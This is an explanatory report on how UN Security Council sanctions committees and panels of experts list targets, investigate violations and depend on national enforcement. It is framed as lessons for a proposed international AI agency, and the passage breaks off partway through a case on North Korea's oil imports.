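# UN Security Council sanctions committees and panels of experts: how they work, who enforces for them, and what an international AI agency could copy

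## What the Security Council can order and what it cannot do itself

The United Nations Security Council is the fifteen-member body to which UN member states have given primary responsibility for international peace and security. Sanctions are its main form of pressure short of military force. Some have only banned weapons sales to one rebel army, while others have halted nearly all trade with a country. Most sanctions now are arms embargoes, travel bans and asset freezes. An asset freeze requires everyone within a state's jurisdiction to block a listed party's money and property and not to provide that party with any more. A sanctions regime is the set of measures the Council has ordered about one country, group or threat.

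The Council decides on these measures, and others carry them out. It employs nobody who could close a bank account, search a container or try a smuggler. Anyone designing an international AI agency, a proposed treaty body that would monitor whether states and companies comply with an AI agreement, would face the same split between deciding and enforcing, which the UN has dealt with for several decades.

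### The powers in the Charter

The Council's authority comes from a few articles of the United Nations Charter, the organisation's founding treaty of 1945. Under Article 39, the Council must first determine that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Under Article 41, it may then decide on measures "not involving the use of armed force" and call on member states to apply them. Article 41 does not use the word "sanctions", but its examples include cutting economic relations, transport links, post and radio, and diplomatic ties.

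The Charter's drafters deliberately left Article 41 loose. Security Council Report's *UN Sanctions* (2013), a guide from an independent organisation that follows the Council's work, contrasts it with the equivalent clause in the Covenant of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor. The League's clause covered only wars between states, fixed the form of sanctions in advance, and put no central body in charge of deciding on them. The Charter's drafters changed all three features. The Council has since used Article 41 against coups, civil wars, terrorist groups and nuclear programmes, and to create criminal tribunals for Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia.

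Article 25 of the UN Charter makes Security Council decisions binding, because members "agree to accept and carry out" them. Article 48 requires all member states, or those the Council chooses, to take the necessary action, both directly and through the international agencies they belong to. If a state's obligations under the Charter conflict with its obligations under any other treaty, the Charter prevails under Article 103. A government that has promised free movement of capital in an investment treaty therefore cannot use that promise as a reason not to freeze a sanctioned company's assets. It also cannot object that its banks are a domestic matter, because Article 2, which protects states' domestic affairs from the UN, makes an express exception for enforcement measures of this kind.

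These duties fall on states, which are the parties to the Charter. In most legal systems, a bank has no legal obligation to follow a Council decision until its own government has turned that decision into domestic law.

States also bear the costs of sanctions, some more than others. Article 50 gives a country that suffers special economic problems from carrying out sanctions the right to consult the Council about them, but no right to compensation. In an early case, in 1973, the Council acknowledged the hardship that sanctions on Southern Rhodesia had caused in neighbouring Zambia.

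### Who votes, and what a veto can stop

China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members of the Council. The General Assembly, where every UN member has a vote, elects the other ten members for two-year terms. Under Article 27, a resolution needs nine votes in favour, and on anything other than procedure those must include "the concurring votes of the permanent members". In practice, only a permanent member's vote against a resolution counts as a veto, and the resolution can still pass if a permanent member abstains, although Article 27 read literally would not allow that.

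According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Does the UN Security Council Do?*, Russia (including the Soviet years) had vetoed 162 resolutions by August 2026 and the United States had vetoed 95. France and the United Kingdom have not used the veto since 1989. A veto defeats a resolution even if a large majority supports it. On 17 September 2026, eleven members voted to extend the mandate of the experts monitoring sanctions on Iran and two abstained, but the resolution failed because Russia and China voted against it, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*.

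That vote was open to a veto, although it concerned a small group of investigators and imposed nothing new on Iran. *A Primer on Subsidiary Bodies of Sanctions Committees* (Kapoor, 2024), a guide written at Harvard Law School for states joining the Council, explains that setting up or renewing such a group is a substantive decision, not a procedural one, so a permanent member may veto it.

The effect of a veto therefore depends on which parts of a regime have an end date. Measures without one stay in force until the Council votes to lift them, and any permanent member can veto that decision. The investigators nearly always work on a fixed term, typically a year, and need a fresh vote to continue. A veto therefore tends to keep sanctions in place but can end the monitoring of them. After the September vote, the British ambassador, Sarah MacIntosh, told the General Assembly that the sanctions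 on Iran were still "binding on every Member State", according to *UK Says UN Sanctions on Iran Remain in Force* (2026). Russia and China deny that those sanctions exist at all. If the measures also expire, a single veto can end the whole regime. This happened with Mali in August 2023, when Russia vetoed the renewal of the travel ban and asset freeze on people obstructing the country's peace agreement.

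### Committees, panels and the Secretariat

Article 29 allows the Council to create whatever subsidiary bodies it thinks it needs. For sanctions it usually creates two.

A sanctions committee administers one regime. Its members are diplomats from the fifteen states on the Council, and it is usually known by the number of the resolution behind it. The 1718 Committee handles North Korea, for example, and the 1737 Committee handles Iran. The committee decides which people, companies or ships to list as subject to the sanctions, and any one of the fifteen members can block a decision. The chair runs the meetings, briefs the Council and manages requests to add or remove names, and almost always comes from one of the elected members, as Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) explains.

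That arrangement was working badly in 2026. The Council's members could not agree on a list of chairs, mainly because Russia and China refused to accept a chair for the Iran committee, and the deadlock had not ended by mid-August, according to *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (Massoud, 2026). The state holding the Council's rotating monthly presidency did the chairs' urgent work. Most of their other work was delayed, and committees went without briefings from their own experts between reports.

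Those experts form the other body, the panel of experts. (Some panels are called a "group of experts" or "monitoring team", but the differences are small.) A panel is a handful of specialists who collect information on how states are applying the sanctions, investigate suspected violations and report what they find. It may suggest names for listing, but the committee or the Council decides. The experts serve as individuals on short consultants' contracts and may not take instructions from any government. Kapoor writes that the short contracts are meant to keep them independent of the institution, although critics reply that relying on the UN for logistics limits that independence.

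The UN Secretariat, the organisation's permanent staff, supports both. The Security Council Affairs Division, part of the Secretariat's Department of Political and Peacebuilding Affairs (DPPA), recruits and manages the experts, and the division's Subsidiary Organs Branch does much of the daily work. Announcing a new listing is about as close as UN staff come to putting it into effect. The Libya committee added a ship to its list on 24 November 2026, and the next afternoon the branch e-mailed states, regional organisations and private recipients. The e-mail linked to a press release, a diplomatic note to every mission in New York and an updated list in a machine-readable format. It appears in Mr. Sanctions' *Security Council Committee concerning Libya Adds Vessel to Its Sanctions List* (2026), a post on a website about sanctions.

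A panel works under the direction of its committee and reports to the committee or, through it, to the Council. The committee answers to the Council, which means its fifteen diplomats answer to their own ambassadors. The Secretariat has no vote at any stage.

### How investigators came into it

For its first decades, the sanctions system had committees but no investigators. The Council's first sanctions were voluntary, on South Africa in 1963 and on Southern Rhodesia in 1965, after Rhodesia's white minority government declared independence from Britain. The Council asked for a small group of experts on South Africa in 1963, but their job was to advise on what to do about apartheid, not to investigate violations. In 1964 they recommended economic sanctions if the government did not meet certain conditions.

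In May 1968 the Council imposed comprehensive, binding sanctions on Rhodesia and set up its first sanctions committee. The committee read the Secretary-General's reports on how states were applying the sanctions and could ask governments about trade that appeared to evade them. A second committee followed in 1977, when the arms embargo on South Africa became mandatory. Both committees depended on what governments chose to tell them, including governments whose own firms might be involved in the trade.

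In the 1990s the Council imposed sanctions far more often. After seeing what comprehensive embargoes did to ordinary people, above all in Iraq, it moved towards targeted measures against particular armed groups, leaders and goods. Targeted measures need much more information than general ones. Under a total embargo a customs officer can stop almost everything, but an embargo on one rebel movement is only useful if somebody knows who buys for it, under what names and through which airstrips, and diplomats in New York did not have that information.

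The Council first tried to address this in 1995, when it created a commission of inquiry to look into reported breaches of the Rwandan arms embargo. It recommended that the commission consist of five to ten "impartial and internationally respected persons". Kapoor cites an assessment that the embargo had gone virtually unenforced before the commission and was closely observed afterwards, but this does not show that fewer weapons arrived.

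The model that lasted came from Angola. The Council had put an arms and fuel embargo on the rebel movement UNITA in September 1993. In 1999 Robert Fowler, the Canadian diplomat chairing the Angola committee, concluded that hardly anyone was enforcing it. He asked the Council for two expert panels, each with six months to trace UNITA's arms, oil, diamonds and money. The Council agreed, and the two soon merged into one, with veterans of the Rwanda commission among its members. In March 2000 the panel published what became known as the Fowler report, which accused private companies and government figures, including sitting heads of state, of helping UNITA get around the embargo.

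Earlier committees had been very unlikely to do that, because their members were states with relations to protect. The panel could not fine anybody, and its only tool was publicity. Panels for Sierra Leone, Liberia and Somalia soon followed, as did a monitoring body for the sanctions on Al-Qaida and the Taliban. The Council also began to create a sanctions regime and its investigators in the same resolution.

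### The system in late 2026

In 2025 DPPA's *The Changing Face of UN Sanctions* counted 14 regimes, each with its own committee, and nine expert bodies serving ten of those committees. One monitoring team serves two committees, the one on the Taliban and the one on the Islamic State and Al-Qaida. The count leaves out Iran, whose sanctions came back in September 2025 through a disputed procedure called snapback. The table includes Iran, which brings the total to 15 regimes and 15 committees, still with nine expert bodies. The table's dates come from the United Nations register of sanctions committees.

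| Regime | Committee | Begun | Expert body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al-Shabaab (Somalia) | 751 | 1992 | Panel |
| Islamic State and Al-Qaida | 1267 | 1999 | Monitoring team |
| Iraq (assets of Saddam Hussein's government) | 1518 | 2003 | None |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo | 1533 | 2004 | Group of experts |
| Sudan (Darfur) | 1591 | 2005 | Panel |
| Lebanon (2005 Beirut bombing) | 1636 | 2005 | None |
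| North Korea | 1718 | 2006 | None since a Russian veto in 2024 |
| Iran (disputed) | 1737 | 2006, restored 2025 | None; renewal vetoed in 2026 |
| Libya | 1970 | 2011 | Panel |
| Taliban | 1988 | 2011 | Shares the monitoring team above |
| Guinea-Bissau | 2048 | 2012 | None |
| Central African Republic | 2745 (earlier 2127) | 2013 | Panel |
| Yemen | 2140 | 2014 | Panel |
| South Sudan | 2206 | 2015 | Panel |
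| Haiti | 2653 | 2022 | Panel |

Five sanctions regimes have no investigators. Three of them are fairly quiet. Lebanon's, for example, had produced no listings by 2013, eight years after it began. The other two, North Korea and Iran, are the only regimes on the list that the Council created to stop a state from acquiring nuclear weapons.

### What the UN does not have

National implementers do all the physical and financial work in a sanctions case. These are the governments, regulators, customs services, courts and banks that carry out UN decisions. The UN itself has no bank supervisors or customs service. Its main court, the International Court of Justice, hears disputes between states and could not try a shipping agent. The panels of experts have no judicial powers and cannot compel anyone to produce a document.

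The Charter's drafters gave more thought to how the Council would obtain armed forces than to how it would enforce economic sanctions. Article 43 provides for agreements under which members would make armed forces available to the Council. For economic measures, there is only the general duty in Articles 25 and 48 to carry out the Council's decisions, with no standing staff or agreed procedure. The Council could arguably have created a sanctions court or inspectorate under Article 41, as it did two criminal tribunals, but it never has. States that guard their own police and banking powers have had little reason to suggest it.

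This arrangement lets the Council impose obligations on all 193 member states without paying for any customs posts, and an asset freeze stays in force even if a panel's mandate expires. But the Angolan embargo had bound every member state for more than five years before Fowler's panels began to find out who was breaking it.

In an imaginary case, the Council has placed an arms embargo on a country in civil war, with a committee and a panel. A trading company in another country sells drone engines to one of the militias and declares them as pump parts. An expert on the panel photographs the serial number on a wrecked drone, the manufacturer identifies the buyer, and the panel writes to the trading company's government for customs and bank records, which the government may or may not send. The panel describes the sale in its report. A member state proposes the company for listing, nobody on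 the committee objects before the deadline, and the Subsidiary Organs Branch e-mails the new name around the world. Finance ministries and regulators pass it to their banks. Screening software at the company's bank finds a match, and a compliance officer blocks the account and tells the regulator. Some months later the panel's term runs out, and the Council votes on whether to give it another year.

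## How a committee decides whom to list and what to exempt

In the imaginary drone case, the trading company was listed because one government proposed it and no committee member objected in time. Committees make most of their decisions this way, in writing and without a vote. Each committee has its own guidelines. The 1267 Committee, which handles the Islamic State and Al-Qaida, follows the UN Security Council's *Guidelines of the Committee for the Conduct of Its Work* (2023). The 1718 Committee on North Korea follows similar steps with some different deadlines.

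### From a proposal to a name on the list

Any UN member state can propose a name for listing, whether or not it sits on the Council. A panel of experts can recommend one, but the 1267 Committee acts only on submissions from states, so a government must sponsor the panel's recommendation.

Before proposing a name, a government should if possible contact the country where the target lives, holds citizenship or is registered as a company. The proposing government then fills in a form with identifying details, such as aliases, birth date and passport numbers for a person, or registration number and subsidiaries for a company. Banks later need these details to tell the target from others with the same name. The government also submits a statement of case explaining how the target meets the listing criteria, any links to parties already on the list, and the type of evidence, such as intelligence,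 court records or the target's own admissions. It can keep parts of the statement confidential and ask the committee not to reveal who made the proposal.

The Council sets the listing criteria in its resolutions. The criterion for the 1267 list is association with the Islamic State or Al-Qaida. According to Security Council Report's *Fact Sheet on the 1718 Democratic People's Republic of Korea Sanctions Committee* (2018), the North Korea criteria cover those who work on or support the country's nuclear and missile programmes, are responsible for its policies on them, or help it evade sanctions. The 1267 guidelines do not require a criminal charge or conviction, because listings are meant to be preventive.

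The chair sends the proposal to all fifteen members. In the 1267 Committee, members also get a short summary of reasons, drafted by the monitoring team, and have ten working days to respond. The 1718 Committee usually allows five. Under this no-objection procedure, a proposal passes unless a committee member objects by the deadline.

An objection stops the proposal. A member that is not ready to object can place a hold, which is a request for more time, and other members can add their own. In the 1267 Committee, the holding member must give reasons and report on its progress after three months. A hold can last six months, and the committee can allow three more in "extraordinary circumstances". If nobody has objected by then, the target is listed. The 1718 Committee has similar time limits, but a proposal still on hold when they expire is permanently removed from consideration, according to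 an Agence France-Presse report published by Channels TV, *China, Russia Block US Push For UN Sanctions On N. Koreans* (2022). If that is right, a member can defeat a North Korea listing without formally objecting.

Once the 1267 Committee has listed someone, the Secretariat has three working days to ask Interpol for a special notice and to write to the country where the person is thought to be. That country's government is then supposed to inform the person. The guidelines provide no hearing before the listing, which is one reason people have challenged their listings in court.

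The Council can also bypass its committee and name targets in a resolution. It has done most of its North Korea listings this way. The UN Security Council's *Sanctions List Materials* show that resolutions from 2013 to 2017 named 74 people and 42 entities, while the committee had chosen only five people and 12 entities by the end of 2014.

### Corrections and removals

Entries need correcting when companies move or someone finds a missing passport number. States, international organisations and the monitoring team can all send in new details. The team advises the 1267 Committee within four weeks on whether to use them, and the committee decides. Every year the committee also reviews entries that are too vague to use, people who have reportedly died, companies that have closed, and any name it has not looked at for three years. If it reaches no decision by the end of the year, the name stays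 on the list.

Any state can ask for a removal at any time. Removals ordinarily follow the same procedure as listings, so a single member can keep somebody on the list. That is hard on a person listed by mistake, particularly if no government will argue for them. For the 1267 list, the Council created an Ombudsperson, an independent official who takes petitions from listed people, collects information from governments and reports to the committee. If the Ombudsperson recommends removal and some members object, the name still comes off 60 days after the chair circulates the request, unless all fifteen members oppose it or one of them asks the Council to decide. The same rule applies when the state that proposed the listing wants to withdraw it.

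The North Korea list has no such safeguard. A listed person can petition through their own government or a UN contact office called the focal point, but removal still needs consensus.

### Exemptions

Without exemptions, an asset freeze would leave a listed person unable to buy food. The state holding the money can notify the 1267 Committee that it intends to release enough for basic expenses, which include rent, medicine, taxes and reasonable legal fees. The payment goes ahead unless all fifteen committee members agree to refuse it within three working days. Any other payment counts as an "extraordinary" expense, and the whole committee must approve it. For the North Korea sanctions, the 1718 Committee has five working days to refuse a payment for basic expenses, and the Security Council also exempts money that the country's diplomatic missions need for their work.

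The table gives the rules of the 1267 Committee.

| Request | Time allowed | What one member can do |
|---|---|---|
| Add a name | 10 working days | Block it |
| Remove a name, at any state's request | 10 working days | Keep the name on |
| Remove a name, on the Ombudsperson's advice or at the proposing state's request | 10 working days, or 60 days in all if a member objects | Delay it or send it to the Council |
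| Release money for basic expenses | 3 working days | Nothing without the other fourteen |
| Release money for extraordinary expenses | 5 working days | Refuse |
| Let a listed person travel | 10 days | Refuse |

In a place run by a listed group, an aid agency that paid a port fee or a local tax could break the asset freeze, and asking a committee for permission each time was slow. In December 2022 the Council adopted resolution 2664, which made a standing exception to asset freezes across the UN's sanctions regimes. UN bodies, certain humanitarian organisations and their partners may now make payments and supply goods necessary for aid or other basic human needs without asking first. The exception initially applied to the 1267 regime for only two years, but in December 2024 the Council extended it with no end date.

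Resolution 2664 leaves bans on particular goods in place. North Korea may not import most machinery, for example, so an aid group that wants to send a water pump still needs the 1718 Committee's consent. The committee updated its instructions for such requests in June 2023 (UN Security Council, *Security Council 1718 Sanctions Committee Approves Updates to Implementation Notice on Humanitarian*, 2023).

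### Five North Koreans in January 2022

On 12 January 2022, after a series of North Korean missile tests, the United States imposed its own sanctions on people it accused of supplying the country's weapons programmes. The same day, its UN ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, announced that the United States was also proposing UN sanctions. The proposal went to the 1718 Committee's chair, Mona Juul of Norway, according to Security Council Report's *February 2022 Monthly Forecast* (2022).

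It named five North Koreans. One, Choe Myong Hyon, was based in Russia, and the US Treasury said he had supported a North Korean weapons institute already under sanctions. The other four were in China and represented organisations that belonged to the same institute.

Committee members had until 2000 GMT on 20 January to respond to the US proposal, according to AFP's report in SpaceWar, *China blocks US push for UN sanctions on N.Koreans* (2022). China placed a hold that day, and Russia followed. China told the other members it needed more time to study the proposal, and Russia said the United States had not provided enough evidence, according to diplomats quoted in Al Jazeera's *China, Russia block US bid to sanction North Koreans at UN* (2022). The rules allow a hold for either reason, but the five men worked in China and Russia. The committee considers its cases in private, so outsiders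 could not judge whether the evidence was thin.

### How a block differs from a veto

Four months later, on 26 May 2022, China and Russia blocked another measure against North Korea, this time by a public veto. The other thirteen Council members voted for the resolution, which would have tightened the sanctions. Under a rule the General Assembly had adopted a month earlier, every veto leads to an Assembly debate within ten working days. Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea)* (2022) gives 8 June as the date set for this one. A hold in a committee does not lead to a debate. The member that places it explains its reasons to the other fourteen members and the proposing state, and the public may hear of it only if a diplomat talks to a reporter.

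The other difference is that any of the fifteen members can block a committee decision, while only the five permanent members can veto a Council resolution. In 2020 Germany and Belgium, then elected members, joined the United States, Britain and France in blocking Pakistan's attempt to add Indian nationals to the 1267 list (Singh 2020, Press Trust of India). An elected member's block is weaker because its holds lapse when it leaves the Council, after two years at most. The proposing state can also take a blocked case to the Council, where nine votes are enough if no permanent member vetoes. Neither limit applies to a permanent member, which keeps its seat and can veto the proposal in the Council.

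Western governments use the block too. In September 2025 Pakistan and China proposed listing the Balochistan Liberation Army, a separatist group that attacks targets in Pakistan. The United States had put the group on its own terrorist list a month earlier. But the United States, Britain and France blocked the proposal because they saw too little evidence of links to Al-Qaida or the Islamic State, according to *US, UK, France block Pakistan, China's bid to sanction Balochistan Liberation Army* (Upadhyaya, 2025). In February 2026 Pakistan's ambassador was still asking the Council to act on the request (The News, 2026). Outlook India reported that the three countries blocked it again in June. The timing fits the committee's rules, since a hold expires after nine months and the group would then have been listed automatically if no one had objected.

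Their reason was at least relevant to the criteria, since a violent group can have no connection to Al-Qaida. Pakistan's proposals to list Indian nationals also show why some states value consensus. If a simple majority were enough, a government with enough allies on the committee could use the list against a rival's citizens.

The more common argument for consensus is that it gets the states that have to enforce the listing to accept it. Four of the five North Koreans were in China. If the other members had outvoted China, its police and banks would have had a legal duty to act against the men but might well have done very little.

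Opponents reply that consensus lets powerful states protect their partners, and the North Korean case supports them. Even if China and Russia had not enforced a listing, it would have bound every other country, so the five men would have had trouble using a bank or crossing a border elsewhere. When people move money through several countries, the host government's acceptance matters less than supporters of consensus assume. The Council has already decided that one objection is not enough to keep a person on the 1267 list against the Ombudsperson's advice, but it has not made a similar exception for adding names.

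### What the chair can do

The chair mostly controls timing. In the 1267 Committee the chair can call a meeting whenever one seems necessary, shorten a deadline for an urgent listing, and talk privately to members who disagree. If no relevant government has answered the committee's questions about a listed person for three years, the chair can propose removing the name. But the chair cannot override a hold, and cannot list or exempt anybody alone.

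Permanent members do much of the drafting of resolutions but usually leave elected members to chair the committees. In early 2022, for instance, the United States drafted the Council's texts on North Korea, while Norway chaired the sanctions committee. An ambassador from a country with little stake in a conflict is easier for the others to accept, and chairing gives elected members some influence over sanctions that the permanent members largely designed. But as Kapoor points out, elected members often lack the expertise and staff that permanent members have built up over decades, and a chair who has learned the job soon has to leave.

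Since 2016 the Council has aimed to choose the next year's chairs by 1 October, but it has never met that deadline, according to Security Council Report's *December 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). It did not agree on the 2025 chairs until 29 May 2025, and Massoud reported that it still had not agreed on any 2026 chairs by mid-August 2026.

### Committees that have stopped working

The Council seldom closes a committee that has nothing to do. The Lebanon and Guinea-Bissau committees still exist, although Security Council Report described both as dormant in late 2025.

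A low number of meetings is only a weak warning sign, because committees do much of their work in writing. The 1718 Committee met only four times in 2017, yet the Council added 40 people to its list that year by naming them in resolutions. A list that has stopped growing is better evidence. The 1718 list had 80 people and 75 entities in September 2018, and Sanctions Intel's *UN DPRK (North Korea) Sanctions Committee (Resolution 1718)*, an unofficial tracker, gave the same totals in June 2026. Front companies can change their names and managers in weeks, so a list that has not grown in nearly eight years probably misses much of the trade it should stop.

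Governments had also become less willing to report to the committee. By August 2018, 110 states had reported on how they were carrying out the March 2016 resolution on North Korea, but only 60 had reported on the December 2017 resolution, although the 90-day deadline for both had passed.

Committees also leave their experts' recommendations unanswered, which Kapoor lists among the main problems panels face. The *Compendium* of the High Level Review of United Nations Sanctions finds that committees have not left all the monitoring to panels, since they write to governments and hold consultations after a report, but that they mostly react to reports and rarely ask a panel to look into anything specific. A panel can therefore spend months tracing a shipment and recommend listing a company that no government then proposes.

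## How a panel of experts investigates and proves a violation

The experts who trace such shipments have little more legal power than a journalist, but some governments talk to them because they have a mandate from the Security Council. They have to report on a fixed date, even if they have not finished investigating.

### Setting up a panel

A panel's year starts with a Council resolution that sets the panel's tasks, size and end date. Some mandates go beyond investigating violations and suggesting names for the sanctions list. Kapoor gives the example of the former Liberia panel, which also had to monitor the humanitarian and economic effects of the sanctions.

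Panels are small. In early 2024, shortly before it ended, the North Korea panel had eight experts, and the monitoring team on the Islamic State, Al-Qaida and the Taliban had ten. The other seven panels had five or six each, for a total of 56 experts covering ten sanctions regimes. Most worked from home, but the Somalia panel was in Nairobi and the two largest groups were in New York. A panel costs in the low millions of dollars a year. The UN's regular budget pays for all of them except the monitoring team, which depends on voluntary contributions from states. Experts get no paid leave or medical insurance, and Kapoor reports that two people with similar experience on the same panel may earn different amounts.

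The Secretariat's Security Council Affairs Division finds the candidates by keeping a roster of specialists, advertising openings, asking governments for nominations and taking referrals from former experts. The advertised requirements are generally an advanced degree, ten years' experience with at least three in the field, and the ability to draft reports in English. The Council's resolution normally doesn't specify which specialisms a panel needs, so the division decides this with Council members.

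The division then sends its proposed names to the sanctions committee, where any member can object. A member that places a hold on a 1267 listing must explain why, but a member that objects to an expert need not give any reason. Most objections come from permanent members, according to one of the people Kapoor interviewed. Gregory Johnsen, a former member of the Yemen panel whom Kapoor cites, called his 2018 account of losing the job *Russia Got Me Fired From the U.N.*

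A dispute over who is appointed to a panel can use up much of the panel's year, because the resolution fixes its end date. In 2023, a disagreement among Western members, Russia and China over a British expert delayed the North Korea panel. Committee members placed holds on nominees for the Central African Republic panel in 2025, and Russia and China later kept the restored Iran panel from forming.

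The Secretariat is supposed to consider regional balance and gender when it chooses experts, but it has found both difficult. Women made up 36% of the experts in 2020. Under an informal understanding from 2009, each of the five permanent members got one of the eight seats on the North Korea panel. On other panels, when an expert resigns, the replacement often comes from the same country. One person told Kapoor that the panels were "institutionalized cartels", in which referrals and automatic reappointments replaced open hiring.

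Once the committee has accepted the names, the Secretary-General announces them in a letter to the Council's president. The new experts spend five to seven days in briefings on law, ethics and security. One of them acts as coordinator, and the panel sends the committee a programme of work for the year.

New experts may not inherit much from their predecessors. Canada's foreign ministry asked four sanctions specialists how well the panels were working, and published their answers in *UN sanctions expert panels and monitoring mechanisms* (Human Security Research and Outreach Program, 2006). An early monitoring group on Al-Qaida and the Taliban had left its successor few files or none, and a former member of another panel still had files in a family apartment. The specialists agreed that the UN needed a shared database, partly because the same companies and officials kept turning up in different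 investigations. Some committees have since required their panels to store information in a shared database, but Kapoor found that handovers were still unsystematic in 2024.

### Finding things out without powers of search

A panel cannot subpoena anybody, so a company can refuse to hand over its invoices without breaking any rule. The experts cannot enter a warehouse or board a ship without consent, and they cannot fine or arrest the people they investigate. The Council urges states to cooperate but rarely acts against those that do not. A specialist in the Canadian consultation called this a "legal limbo", because panels have to name violators but cannot make them answer questions.

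Legally, a state may not arrest experts or seize their papers for work they do on a mission. This protects them from governments that recognise the UN's immunities, but it is little use against a militia.

Most investigations require many letters. The coordinator signs a request for information, and the Secretariat sends it to a government, a company or an individual. The panel might ask a customs service who collected a container, or ask a manufacturer which customer bought an engine with a particular serial number. In 2016 the North Korea panel reported that about 40% of its requests to member states were still unanswered. Panels often publish a list of their correspondence at the back of the report, so other governments will know if a government ignores a letter.

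Experts also travel to the region and interview witnesses, officials and sometimes the suspects. They need visas, which Rwanda refused to two experts on the Congo group in 2013 after the group had accused it of breaking the arms embargo. Travel can be difficult even when the host country cooperates. According to the Human Security Research and Outreach Program, experts in 2006 found it extremely hard to change a flight or rent a four-wheel-drive vehicle, and they lent each other travel money because the UN was so slow to reimburse them.

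The rest of the evidence comes from records and sensors. No single type is usually enough, for the reasons in the table.

| Evidence | What a panel can learn from it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs and serial numbers | Who made a weapon or component, and often its first buyer | The trail may stop at a middleman |
| Satellite images | Where a ship, truck or aircraft was at a given moment | The cargo is usually out of sight |
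| Ship-tracking signals | A ship's declared identity and route | Crews can switch off the transponder or transmit a false identity |
| Trade statistics | Goods that one country records as exports and the other does not record as imports | Mistakes and different product codes can look the same as smuggling |
| Company records | Directors, shareholders and shared addresses | Some registries are closed, and owners use nominees |
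| Intelligence from states | Where to look, and sometimes intercepted messages or bank details | The state chooses what to share and may forbid publication |

Panels also get help from peacekeeping missions and from bodies such as Interpol and the World Customs Organization, but they depend heavily on goodwill. For example, the monitoring team on Al-Qaida and the Taliban does not publicly assess individual states, because it needs their security services to keep talking to it. This probably gets the team more information, but it also means its reports don't show outsiders which governments are failing to apply the sanctions.

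One of the Canadian ministry's specialists thought most gaps in panel reports came from this lack of cooperation, and "no amount of rearranging" procedures in New York would fix it. The others put more weight on better records and legal training. Both would help, but neither would let an expert see a bank statement that the bank's government refuses to release.

### How much proof is enough

Kapoor cites a description of the standard of proof that a panel of experts usually applies as closer to a "preponderance of evidence", meaning that the violation more likely happened than not. A panel is not a court and does not have to prove a violation beyond reasonable doubt. Panels have considerable freedom in how they meet the standard.

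The main guidance for panels of experts is a report that a Security Council working group on sanctions issued in December 2006 (S/2006/997). The working group advised panels to rely on authentic documents, physical evidence and the experts' own observations, with photographs where possible. It also advised them to corroborate their findings through credible sources, identify those sources where they can, explain their methods in their reports, and give parties they plan to accuse a right of reply.

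In *Resolution 1732 (2006)*, adopted unanimously, the Council took note of the working group's methods "with interest" and asked its subsidiary bodies to do the same, but it did not make the advice binding. Panels have largely followed the advice to publish their methods, and many of their reports cite S/2006/997 as the standard they try to meet.

The UN's lawyers reportedly also advise panels to have two independent, verifiable sources for every allegation, although Kapoor could not establish whether panels always do. If two governments pass on the same intercepted message, the panel still has only one source. A satellite image of a ship and a port's record of its arrival would count as two, since an error in one would not produce the same error in the other.

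Experts disagree about whether panels need stricter and more uniform rules. Expert group representatives quoted in the *Compendium* thought that clear public methods would make governments feel safer sharing information, and some called the 2006 report useful guidance. Other experts feared that a uniform procedure would make them slower and less independent, because a panel tracing gold smugglers in a war zone works very differently from one that studies missile parts. The Canadian ministry's specialists wanted panels to publish all their evidence in annexes, with a delay for sensitive material. This would let readers check the findings, but panels would lose many of their informants and most of their intelligence.

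A panel usually offers a right of reply by sending the accused person or firm a letter that sets out the allegation and asks for a response before the report is due. A good reply can keep the panel from making a mistake, such as confusing two companies with similar names. But panels have not offered this right consistently. Someone on the sanctions list can ask the committee for removal, but a person or firm named in a report has no established way to get it corrected afterwards. A panel may name somebody as under investigation, later drop the case for lack of evidence, and never say so.

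These weaknesses matter more when somebody acts on a report. A panel's report in December 2000 named the Dutch timber trader Guus Kouwenhoven in connection with arms and diamonds in West Africa, and helped start a Dutch criminal investigation. In 2006 a court convicted him of breaking a UN arms embargo. An appeal court overturned that verdict, but another court retried and convicted him in 2017, more than sixteen years after the panel's report. Prosecutors had to prove the case again to a much higher standard, though they could summon witnesses, a power the panel never had.

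### From draft to publication

Most panels write an interim or midterm report and a final one. The mandate sets the dates regardless of how far the investigation has progressed, so a report may include a half-finished case or leave out a strong lead because a reply has not arrived. The experts also have to agree on the text. Panels have argued over whether this requires consensus or only a large majority, because under consensus one expert could block a finding indefinitely.

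The committee normally sees the report before the public does. On 19 September 2024, for example, the Yemen committee heard its panel present its final report, then questioned the experts, according to the United Nations' *Security Council 2140 Committee Considers Final Report of Panel of Experts* (2024). The panel's report contained ten recommendations for the Security Council and one for the committee. After the Council receives a report, the UN normally translates it and publishes it on its website.

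Neither the committee nor any government can order a panel to change its findings, but they can pressure the experts. A specialist told Kapoor that this was common, particularly from the permanent members. In September 2018 the US ambassador to the UN, Nikki Haley, accused Russia of getting the North Korea panel to remove material about Russian violations from a midterm report. The United States then blocked the amended version.

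Governments can also delay a report they dislike. In 2016 Russia held up a report on Sudan that linked an alleged war criminal to the gold trade. The story was in the press by April, but the UN's published version is dated 22 September. Such leaks make findings harder to suppress, but the accused may read about them in a newspaper, without the panel's evidence and possibly before the text is final.

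A state without a seat on the Council has fewer ways to interfere. Rwanda objected strongly in 2012 when the Congo experts reported that it was supporting the M23 rebel group in breach of the arms embargo, but it could not stop publication. The United States, Britain, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Union then suspended aid to Rwanda. They decided this themselves after reading the report, without the UN requiring it. This is about the strongest effect a panel report has had on a government.

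### The case of North Korea's oil

In December 2017 the Security Council limited North Korea's imports of refined petroleum, such as petrol and diesel, to 500,000 barrels a year. Countries that sell North Korea fuel within the cap must report the amounts to the 1718 Committee. Since then, the dispute has been about unreported deliveries.

Many of these deliveries involve ship-to-ship transfers, which the Council had already banned. A foreign tanker loads fuel at an ordinary port and gives a false destination. It meets a North Korean tanker at sea, often with its transponder off, and the crews pump the fuel across through hoses. The North Korean ship takes the fuel home, and the foreign tanker returns to port with no record of having been near North Korea.

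The panel could reconstruct parts of such a journey. A satellite or patrol aircraft might photograph the two ships side by side. Tracking data would show a gap in the foreign tanker's signal around that time, and company records might reveal who owned the ship. A later image could show the North Korean tanker at an unloading terminal. That was good evidence of a banned transfer, but to show that North Korea had exceeded the cap, the panel also needed to know how much fuel had arrived.

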